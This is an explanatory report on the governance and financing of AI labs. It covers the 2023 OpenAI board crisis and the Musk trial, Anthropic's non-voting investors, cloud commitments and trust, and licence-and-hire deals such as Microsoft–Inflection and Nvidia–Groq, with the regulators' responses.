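Sutskever's testimony supports the view that the threat of losing the employees was the immediate cause. He had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" in a report for the other directors, and he was one of the four who voted unanimously to dismiss him. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his decision a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

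The employees' loyalty to Altman was probably essential to his return. If they had supported the directors, Microsoft could have hired Altman and Brockman but few others, and it would still have needed OpenAI's models. The employees could have threatened to leave even if Microsoft had supported the directors, though they would have had a less attractive place to go. Microsoft's offer made Altman's return faster and more likely, but it is unclear from the evidence whether he would have returned without it.

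### What the trial added

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying a charity he had helped fund, and accused Microsoft of helping them. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out his claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract, but sent to trial his claim that it had aided and abetted OpenAI's breach of duty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) notes that she also rejected his unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft, though he could seek the same remedy through the aiding and abetting claim.

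The documents showed that Microsoft had a lot at stake in November 2023. In a January 2023 memo to its board, Smith had projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero. He also testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving so much of its core AI development to another company.

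Microsoft could not stop OpenAI's directors from dismissing Altman in 2023, but it could refuse to let OpenAI change its structure in 2025. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but had the right to approve major decisions, including the conversion into a public benefit corporation.

These documents are an incomplete record, because Musk's lawyers chose them to support his case. Nadella was testifying for a company that Musk was suing. The text messages are more reliable than either side's later interpretation of them, but they don't include phone calls or what the directors said among themselves.

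The trial ended without a finding on Microsoft's conduct. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they therefore did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach. The judge accepted the advisory verdict and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft welcomed the decision and said it remained committed to working with OpenAI.

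Microsoft's lawyers had argued that Musk's claim was both late and wrong. To win on the second point, Musk would have had to prove that Microsoft knew of a breach and substantially helped it happen. The lawyers said that nobody had told Microsoft of any conditions on Musk's donations. In 2018, Scott had wondered in an email whether OpenAI's large donors knew about its commercial plans. The email suggests that he saw a possible problem, but it doesn't prove that he knew of any condition.

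Microsoft's lawyers argued that Musk had waited too long, relying on a tweet he wrote in September 2020, after Microsoft had licensed GPT-3. It complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), one of the lawyers, Jay Jurata, described the tweet as their whole case on timing. They used it to prove when Musk had formed his suspicions, so Microsoft's victory doesn't establish whether he was right about its influence.

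Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States (The Decoder, 2026). By 22 May he had asked the judge for permission to appeal before the rest of the case ended, and OpenAI had opposed the request. His antitrust claims were also unresolved, and Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought that testimony about intense competition in AI would not make them easier to prove. It is unconfirmed whether the judge has allowed the appeal or ruled on the antitrust claims.

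### Whether a safety-minded board could resist a partner

The dismissal was a poor test of whether a board can put safety first, although many people saw it as a contest between safety and commerce. Sutskever did accuse Altman in his report of creating an environment unsuitable for developing safe AGI, but the directors' public explanation was about Altman's honesty and gave few details. The directors weren't blocking a dangerous model that Microsoft wanted to sell. Employees and partners had to decide whether to support them without knowing exactly what Altman had done.

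Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either, and called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up".

A board with a specific safety concern might do better if it explained its evidence to employees before dismissing the chief executive. Researchers who agreed that a model was dangerous would have less reason to follow the chief executive to another company. OpenAI's directors in 2023 gave Murati less than a day's notice and did nothing to win over the rest of the staff, so their failure doesn't mean that better-prepared directors would also fail.

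The Indian test, which Microsoft ran without approval, was a more direct conflict between a safety process and a partner's plans. OpenAI's main obstacle was enforcement, because its directors could dismiss their own chief executive but had no similar authority over Microsoft's staff or computers. To stop a partner that already has a copy of a model, a lab needs a contractual right to suspend the partner's use of it and must be willing to enforce that right.

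OpenAI now buys computing from several suppliers, so a future board in a dispute with Microsoft could turn to the others. But if most employees sided with the chief executive, those suppliers could also offer them jobs.

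## Non-voting shares, consultation rights and cloud spending commitments

None of the directors Anthropic listed in 2026 worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, and the shares that Amazon and Google hold in it have no voting rights. These partners can still affect what Anthropic does because it relies on them for computing, customers and some of its money.

### Shares without votes

Amazon's investment of about $18 billion includes its original $8 billion and about $5 billion of non-voting preferred shares bought in April 2026. Google invested about $23 billion before the listing and another $10 billion as part of it. Lichtenberg valued Amazon's shares at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion, based on the listing price.

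In March 2025, the New York Times reported from legal filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no votes, board seat or board observer. Fortune (2026) gave the same stake and cap. Anthropic's own filing lists caps of 14.99% for Google and 12% for Amazon, but Zinner notes that each investor can waive its own cap. A cap the investor can waive gives the lab little protection from that investor. It may instead benefit the investor, for instance by keeping its stake below a level that would concern regulators.

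Amazon chose not to waive the cap on its stake in Anthropic for the listing, so some of its loans to the company could not become shares. It still held 14.6% afterwards, apparently more than the cap allows. Either the contract counts shares differently from the prospectus, or the cap only blocks further conversions. The loans are now worth far more as shares than as debt. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), they convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, worth $152.8 billion at the listing price. Amazon would therefore want cash repayment only if Anthropic's share price collapsed.

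In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. When Anthropic listed, both investors bought more shares, which carried no votes.

These firms gave up little by taking shares without votes, since Anthropic's co-founders could have outvoted them anyway. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which also carried no votes. Delaware law still gives non-voting shareholders a vote if the company wants to change its charter in a way that would harm their class of shares in particular.

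Amazon and Google can also sell their shares, which would usually carry votes once sold. A big sale would probably lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. It would also reduce the value of any shares the seller kept, so neither company has much reason to threaten one.

### Conditions on further funding

A partner firm has more influence over money it has promised than over money it has already paid. Google's March 2026 agreement offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing through December 2030. Anthropic can request the money only if it meets targets for revenue over the previous twelve months and conditions under certain computing contracts. Google may defer the part that depends on revenue. Google's share purchase at the listing reduced the remaining amount to $10 billion (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

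Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic offered up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as the computing capacity under their commercial agreements reaches certain levels. Anthropic may have drawn the first instalment, which would explain why Amazon's total is $5 billion more than the sum of its earlier investments. The chipmaker Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, offers credit that Anthropic can use only to pay for that equipment.

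| Partner firm | Invested by late November 2026 | Further funding | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18bn | $10bn to $15bn | Computing capacity reaching set levels |
| Google | About $33bn | Up to $10bn | Revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts |
| Nvidia | $10bn at the listing, plus up to $10bn promised in 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | Unconfirmed; up to $5bn promised in 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
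| Broadcom | About $1bn | Up to $42bn in credit | Use only for rent on leased equipment |

These conditions reward some of Anthropic's decisions over others, though they don't let Google or Amazon choose what it builds. For example, if Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and missed a revenue target, Google could hold back money. Anthropic told investors that it has historically exceeded the targets. It had $131 billion before the listing and expected to net about $117 billion from it, so it could easily manage without Google's $10 billion in December 2026. The condition would matter more in a bad year, when Anthropic would be most likely to need the money and to miss the target.

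### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally elects most of Anthropic's directors, holds a special class of stock with no economic value. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three.

The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four. The trust gained its majority in 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as Anthropic announced. It lost the majority in May when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned, and it had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and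 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. It is unconfirmed whether the trust has since filled the seat.

The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had four in October 2026: the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. According to Anthropic (2026), they own no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The fifth, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the job affected his work as a trustee, but trustees who hope to join the company may find it harder to oppose its management.

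Critics have mostly worried that shareholders could override the trust. Before Anthropic published the trust's rules, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. In an article on the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, Fortune (June 2026) also wrote that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. The LessWrong writer found no such power in Anthropic's charter and assumed it was in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

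Anthropic published the agreement with its October filing. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the co-founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, Amazon and Google can't remove the trust with their non-voting shares, but they could try to persuade the co-founders and employees to remove it.

The trust offers less protection against commercial dependence than against shareholders. If chips were scarce, a supplier could offer Anthropic more of them in return for early access to its next model. The directors chosen by the trust could refuse, but if Anthropic needed the chips to serve its customers, they would face the same pressure to accept as any other directors. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

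The trust can do more before Anthropic signs a contract than after. Its directors could vote against an exclusive licence like the one OpenAI gave Microsoft. The charter in force in October 2026 also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But a new director can't cancel a signed contract, and Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon run until 2036.

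### Consultation rights and advance notice

The FTC staff studied three partnerships and found that at least one included consultation rights, which let the cloud firm's senior executives consult with or advise the lab. One partnership gave the cloud firm input on matters redacted in the published report, and at least one gave the cloud firm advance notice of important decisions.

The staff thought these rights might let cloud firms influence labs, but found that some companies had used them more than others. Microsoft may have held the rights at OpenAI, or Amazon or Google may have held them at Anthropic.

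Advance notice can be useful even to a firm that can't block a lab's decisions. If a lab has to tell its cloud provider 30 days before it signs a contract with a rival, the provider could use the month to offer a lower price, delay a delivery of chips the lab has requested, or prepare a competing product. The lab might then drop the deal, even though its contract with the provider would allow it to go ahead.

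Notice would also let a firm that hoped to buy the lab respond to a rival bidder. The FTC staff found that at least some of the companies saw such a purchase as possible, while others were less receptive to the idea.

It is unconfirmed whether Amazon or Google has consultation rights at Anthropic as of December 2026. Anthropic now has to be more careful about giving either firm important news early, because US rules generally stop listed companies from telling selected shareholders first unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential.

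### How circular spending works

In 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. According to press reports, Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. This is a simple example of circular spending, because the promised spending equals the maximum investment.

The table below shows how this affects Amazon's cash. It assumes that Amazon pays the $4 billion at the start, that Anthropic spends $800 million a year, and that each dollar of cloud sales costs Amazon 60 cents to provide. The 60-cent figure is invented.

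| Amazon's cash | Anthropic spends the full amount | Anthropic fails after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in Anthropic | −$4.00bn | −$4.00bn |
| Cloud sales to Anthropic | +$4.00bn | +$1.60bn |
| Cost of providing the computing | −$2.40bn | −$0.96bn |
| Total | −$2.40bn | −$3.36bn |

If Anthropic spends the full amount, Amazon gets a stake for $2.4 billion instead of $4 billion and can also report $4 billion of cloud sales. Anthropic gets the computing it needs but has to pay its staff with money from other investors or from customers. If Anthropic fails after two years, its cloud spending reduces Amazon's loss by only $640 million. Amazon might recover more by renting the machines to someone else. One cloud firm in the FTC study saw little risk in its partner's commitment because it could resell the equipment's capacity or use it internally.

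Anthropic's commitment to buy computing from Amazon increased Amazon's sales only if Anthropic would have bought less from Amazon without the investment, for example by going to Google.

At least one company in the FTC study said publicly that separate teams made its investment and cloud contract decisions separately. However, FTC staff found documents suggesting that multiple companies saw a link between the two. One cloud firm's list of reasons for its partnerships began with the opportunity for a large cloud commitment. Amazon's 2026 agreement with Anthropic makes a similar link openly, because the amount of computing capacity determines when Anthropic can receive more funding.

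Anthropic's cloud spending commitments have since grown much faster than its partners' investments. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, which has invested $18 billion. Even if all of that investment went back into Amazon's cloud, it would cover only about 16% of the minimum. Most of the money will have to come from customers, other investors or lenders, so the current deal is much less circular than the 2023 one.

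Broadcom's credit is more circular than either. Rijo found that Anthropic can use up to $42 billion in notes, a form of loan, to cover the fees it owes Broadcom for leased equipment. Broadcom accepts the notes in place of rent, so it pays out no cash. It normally charges 9% annual interest, which it adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years on these terms, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

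Amazon got some of its cash back early through its deal, whereas Broadcom has to wait for its rent. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose the rent, the interest and the value of its shares, though it might be able to lease the equipment to another company. Cen and colleagues note that circular relationships can be a sign of a healthy industry or a way to inflate companies' market value. In Anthropic's case, customers use the computing, but its suppliers' sales depend partly on money that they provide.

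### Why it is hard to leave a cloud

Minimum payments like Anthropic's make it expensive to change clouds. Suppose a lab has promised to spend $10 billion with one cloud this year, and another cloud offers the same computing for $7 billion. If the lab moved, it would pay the second cloud $7 billion and still owe the first $10 billion. The second cloud could win this business only by giving its computing away, though it could compete normally for anything the lab needed above the minimum.

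If Anthropic spread its minimum cloud spending evenly over time, it would owe Google roughly $17 billion a year and Amazon $11 billion. Together, these payments equal about 40% of its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $17 billion.

By AIStockWire's count, Anthropic can't cancel about two-thirds of its computing contracts by value unless the supplier fails to meet its obligations. Sean points out that Anthropic pays the three cloud firms only as they deliver the capacity, and it can end parts of Microsoft's contract if the capacity doesn't arrive.

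Anthropic accepts these terms partly because it needs guaranteed capacity. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The filing that gave these figures also put Anthropic's total computing commitments at $895.4 billion, including contracts that depend on future deliveries.

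A lab that leaves its cloud provider can also lose other benefits. The FTC staff found that some labs received much larger discounts from their partners than certain advertised ones, although the staff couldn't compare these with other customers' private deals. Multiple partnerships limited how far a lab could share the benefits with other cloud firms. Anthropic would have a further reason to stay with Amazon, since taking less computing could delay or prevent the remaining investment.

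Moving a model to another cloud takes more engineering work if the chips are different. Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium, while most other clouds rely on Nvidia's. A lab's engineers write low-level code that divides a model's calculations among thousands of chips and uses each chip's memory efficiently. Code written for one type of chip usually needs substantial changes to run well on another. The engineers then have to check that the model still gives equally good answers at an acceptable speed and cost.

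The FTC staff found that the partnerships included plans to develop chips around the labs' models. The lab gets a more efficient chip, and the cloud firm learns what to build. It also becomes more expensive for the lab to switch to another cloud firm, whose chips won't suit its models as well.

Anthropic has reduced this problem by using all three types of chip. It needs engineers who can work with each, but it can move at least some work between suppliers. However, changing cloud provider doesn't always mean changing chipmaker. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031, and will buy some of it from other companies, which would still need Google's chips to provide it.

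### Whether several partners weaken each one's influence

A lab with several partner firms should be better able to refuse any one of them. In an announcement on the website of the Singaporean investor GIC, Anthropic described Claude as the first leading model available on all three of the largest clouds. It had recently arranged up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom. Anthropic also called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", so the three cloud providers are not equally important to it.

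Anthropic sells Claude through three clouds, which limits what any one of them can demand. If Amazon insisted on a much higher fee, Anthropic could encourage customers to buy Claude through Google, Microsoft or Anthropic's own service. None of the three can stop the others from selling Claude, whereas Microsoft could once stop other clouds from selling OpenAI's models.

But Anthropic has become more dependent on its three cloud partners as a group, since nearly half of its revenue now comes through their marketplaces. The fees it paid to sellers like these rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. All three partners also compete with Anthropic and can see its prices.

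Extra suppliers are also less useful when computing capacity is scarce. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft might have no spare machines, or might charge much more for them. Anthropic would have to keep making its minimum payments to both while it looked for a replacement.

The partner firms have diversified too. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership in which Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. On these figures, OpenAI's spending commitment to Amazon is larger than Anthropic's guaranteed minimum. It is unconfirmed how much of the $35 billion Amazon has paid.

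Amazon therefore has less to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than it did when Anthropic was its only large AI partner. OpenAI also plans to use Amazon's Trainium chips, so the two labs may compete for the same chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud firms may give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

Amazon still has good reason to treat Anthropic well. At the listing price, its Anthropic shares were worth more than three times its entire planned investment in OpenAI, excluding its unconverted loans. It would lose a great deal by driving Anthropic's customers away, but it could still favour OpenAI in smaller ways, such as by delivering a new chip to OpenAI first.

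## Deals that license a lab's models and hire its staff

A technology firm can become less dependent on an AI lab by hiring the people who build the lab's models. In a *licence-and-hire deal*, the firm hires a lab's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Journalists often call this a reverse acquihire, because an acquihire means buying a company mainly for its staff. Microsoft set the pattern in AI when it hired nearly everyone at Inflection in March 2024. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have since made similar deals, some of them with companies that don't build models.

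### How the money and the people move

The technology firm first agrees to pay the lab a fee for a licence to its models, usually a non-exclusive one. It then offers jobs to the founders and the researchers it wants. The lab passes much of the fee on to its investors, and the remaining staff continue the business, often under a new chief executive and with a different product.

The licence fee gives a lab's investors a reason to cooperate. If Microsoft had recruited Inflection's founders without paying one, Inflection's investors would have received nothing and been left with a company that had no team. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Poolside, a lab that makes coding models, plans to give its investors all of the $6 billion that Nvidia is paying for a licence.

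The licence also settles claims over intellectual property. Researchers who change jobs still know how their old employer trained its models, and without a licence that employer could sue if they used its methods or code.

A technology firm could get a lab's models and staff by buying its shares, but the firm would also take on the lab's products, debts and legal disputes, and would often have to notify competition authorities and wait for their approval.

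An invented example shows how the choice affects the people involved. A firm is willing to spend $1 billion on a lab. Investors own 60% of the lab, the founders own 20%, and 100 other employees own the remaining 20% in equal parts. The firm can buy all the shares, or it can pay the lab a $600 million licence fee and spend $400 million on pay for the founders and 20 of the employees. If it chooses the licence, the lab distributes the whole fee to shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

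| Who receives the money | Share purchase | Licence and hire |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $600m | $360m |
| Founders and the 20 employees the firm hires | $240m | $544m |
| The 80 employees it doesn't hire | $160m | $96m |

The founders and the people who leave with them gain at everyone else's expense. Investors may still accept the deal, because the founders could resign anyway and leave them with less. In practice, investors often have a right to be paid first, which would increase their payout and reduce what the 80 remaining employees get. Employees may also lose shares they haven't earned yet, though they keep their stake in whatever the company does next.

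### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. It built its own large models and Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and lent it money. Hoffman, already a Microsoft director, was also on Inflection's board.

The most detailed account of the deal is the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the UK regulator's decision on whether it was a merger. The companies had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024 and announced the deal on 19 March. It had five parts:

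- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
- Microsoft made a separate payment for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims over the hiring.
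- Microsoft increased Inflection's existing line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
- Microsoft agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for a time, to give technical support.

The regulator redacted the sums, but Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that Microsoft was paying about $650 million, with $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. The regulator also withheld the number of people who moved, but described them as almost all of Inflection's team. FastAIJobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map* (2026) puts the share at about 70%, but the regulator is the better source because it had both companies' records.

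The support agreement shows how little expertise Inflection had left. The company still owned its models and Pi, but its new staff needed help from the people who had just gone to Microsoft. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it limited how many messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power.

Microsoft told the regulator that it had no reason to buy the company, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or trademark.

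### Why the UK regulator called it a merger

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. Buying "bare assets", such as equipment that a firm could get from anyone, doesn't count. The regulator therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had taken over some of Inflection's business or had only recruited staff and bought a licence.

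Microsoft argued that it had only recruited staff from Inflection. It said that employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers, none of which depended on how many colleagues also accepted, and that some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. It also said that the licence only protected the new employees from being sued for using what they knew, and that Inflection kept Pi and could license its technology to anyone.

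The regulator gave more weight to the result than to the form of the contracts. It found that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately, and that the extra benefit came from the staff having worked together at Inflection. Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects, shared know-how and its own ways of working. The team could start on Copilot at once and continue Inflection's plans for consumer products at Microsoft.

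The individual offers did not change this conclusion, because Microsoft made them only after securing the waiver from Inflection. The Competition and Markets Authority also considered the team more important than the licence, because a model soon loses value without people who can keep improving it. The regulator wrote that the core team and its know-how would have been enough to count as an enterprise, and that the licence reinforced this finding.

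This reasoning weakens the argument that a non-exclusive licence leaves the lab independent. Inflection could legally license its models to other companies, but it no longer had the team to develop new ones.

The regulator also had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection's UK revenue was too small, so the regulator used an alternative test, which requires the two businesses to supply together at least 25% of some product in the UK. Using web visits to chatbots in February 2024, it found a combined share of 60% to 70%, of which Pi contributed no more than 5%. That total included ChatGPT because the regulator assumed for this decision that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, a question it was still investigating separately.

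Weil considers the decision a significant expansion of how the regulator uses its powers, but one that won't apply to every group of employees who change jobs. Hiring five researchers from a lab of several hundred would be unlikely to meet the test, since their work would continue at the lab.

### Why the UK regulator allowed the deal

On 4 September 2024, the regulator cleared the deal after an initial investigation. It found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition in either consumer chatbots or the large models behind them.

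Pi was about as capable as many rival chatbots, but it had a very small share of visits and had failed to gain or keep many users. Competitors told the regulator that Pi's emotional intelligence put little competitive pressure on them and that they could copy its features if customers wanted them. Inflection had barely started selling to businesses, and none of the potential customers who had looked at its models saw any advantage in them over those of established suppliers.

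The finding that the team was valuable enough to count as a business is compatible with the finding that its loss would not harm competition, because Microsoft could benefit greatly from a skilled team even if several other companies had teams just as good. But the evidence of Inflection's weakness was mostly about its products and customers. It is less informative about what the same researchers might have built with more money, which is harder for any regulator to estimate.

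### How the other deals compare

Few of the companies have published their terms, so most prices below come from the press. The figures for Character.AI, Windsurf and Scale AI come from rokosbas's *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*. Tunguz gives $2.5 billion for Character.AI and $14.8 billion for Scale AI. Adept's figures come from FastAIJobs and are the least certain, since Amazon declined to disclose the terms, according to rokosbas's *Your Startup Just Got Acquihired*. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) relies on unnamed sources.

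| Deal | Target's business | Price | Licence | Staff who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | Model lab | About $25m, plus hiring bonuses | Non-exclusive | Co-founders and about 66% of staff | A smaller independent company |
| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | Model lab with a chatbot app | $2.7bn | Non-exclusive | Both co-founders and some researchers | The company and its app |
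| Scale AI and Meta, June 2025 | Data for training models | $14.3bn for a 49% stake | None reported | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and other leaders | The company, which later cut 14% of its staff |
| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | Coding tool | $2.4bn | Non-exclusive | Chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 engineers | Most of the staff and the product, which Cognition bought |
| Groq and Nvidia, December 2025 | AI chips | $17bn | Non-exclusive | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and others | A company valued at $3.5bn in August 2026 |
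| Contextual AI and Google, May 2026 | AI tools for businesses | About $100m | Terms unconfirmed | Chief executive Douwe Kiela and more than 20 researchers | Unconfirmed |
| Poolside and Nvidia, August 2026 | Model lab | $6bn, plus $1bn for new shares | Non-exclusive | Job offers to 109 employees | The company, with all three founders |

Only Adept, Character.AI and Poolside were clearly model labs. The Scale AI deal was also the only one with a different structure, because Meta bought shares, reportedly without voting rights. Amazon used the usual structure with the robotics company Covariant in August 2024, and Nvidia used it with Enfabrica, which makes networking chips, in September 2025. *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Nvidia paid more than $900 million in cash and shares to hire Enfabrica's chief executive and other staff and license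 its technology.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts the price of its licensing deal with Groq at $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year. The widely quoted figure of $20 billion came from a Groq investor who spoke to CNBC, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025).

Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as *goodwill*, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to specific assets. It attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and future development of the technology. About 85% of the recorded value was therefore for something other than the existing technology, although Nvidia announced the deal as a licence. Nvidia bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts.

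The Poolside deal leaves more of the company in place. Nvidia gets the software that Poolside uses to build models, and the Poolside staff it hires are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models, according to Open Source For You. The $1 billion investment values Poolside at $12 billion before the new money, so it should give Nvidia a stake of about 7.7%. Poolside told its investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acquihire.

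### How EU and German authorities treated the Inflection deal

Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which was too small for the Commission to review under the usual revenue thresholds. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in an unrelated case that countries can't refer deals to the Commission if they have no power to review those deals themselves. The seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter without assessing the effect on competition. It had already concluded that the deal was a merger in substance, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market.

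Germany's Federal Cartel Office also concluded that November that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could not review. German law covers some expensive purchases of companies with little revenue, but only if the acquired company has substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection did not. The British, German and EU authorities all considered the deal a merger, although Microsoft considered it recruitment, but only the British authority could rule on whether it harmed competition.

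### How US authorities have responded

In the US, companies must report large deals in advance under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act and then wait, usually for 30 days, while the FTC or the Justice Department does an initial review. Mintz (2026) explains that the duty applies when a company acquires "assets or stock". Hiring people normally doesn't count as either. An exclusive patent licence can count as buying an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't. Non-voting shares are exempt, which may help explain why Meta took non-voting shares in Scale AI.

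US agencies began asking about these deals in 2024. Press reports that summer described FTC inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, and Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. It is unconfirmed whether any of these inquiries is still open.

In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine such deals to "make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to LexisNexis' *US FTC to scrutinise Big Tech’s talent acquisition deals*. He also blamed the previous administration's aggressive enforcement for pushing companies into this workaround, according to Stocktwits' *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*.

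Nvidia's deal with Groq has attracted the most attention. The companies did not report it for review in advance, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia in March 2026 that the deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny". Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that antitrust agencies can still challenge such a deal even if the companies did not have to report it.

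The Justice Department opened an investigation soon after Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which relays a New York Times report from September. The department has formally asked Nvidia for information. It could fine the company but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq's story an example of the American system "working as designed". The department had reached no conclusion by September, and whether it has done so since is unconfirmed.

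A fine for failing to report the deal would hardly deter Nvidia. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 a day, so a year-long breach would cost about $19 million, or 0.1% of what Nvidia agreed to pay. A ruling that Nvidia should have reported the deal would matter more, because other companies could no longer assume that this structure avoids review.

Nvidia's accounts may make its position harder to defend. Nvidia recorded goodwill from the Groq deal, which accounting rules allow only when a company takes over something that counts as a business, so it treated the deal as more than a licence when it reported to investors. But accounting and merger rules define their terms differently, so the goodwill entry doesn't settle whether Nvidia acquired "assets" under the filing law.

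### Avoiding merger review or rescuing a lab

Critics believe that large firms use these deals to get the benefits of a takeover while avoiding scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, argues that the deals often hollow out the company left behind. Inflection, for example, gave up its main ambition as soon as its team left. Character.AI also stopped building its own large models after its deal with Google, according to the Financial Times.

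The deals can treat employees very unequally. After OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf failed, Google hired the company's chief executive, other leaders and about 40 engineers, but left most of the staff behind. A few days later Cognition, a rival maker of coding tools, agreed to buy the rest of the company. It paid out the remaining employees, let newer ones keep shares they hadn't worked long enough to earn, and let others own theirs sooner, according to AIwire (2025). The remaining employees did well because Cognition bought the company, but staff at a company with no second buyer might get nothing.

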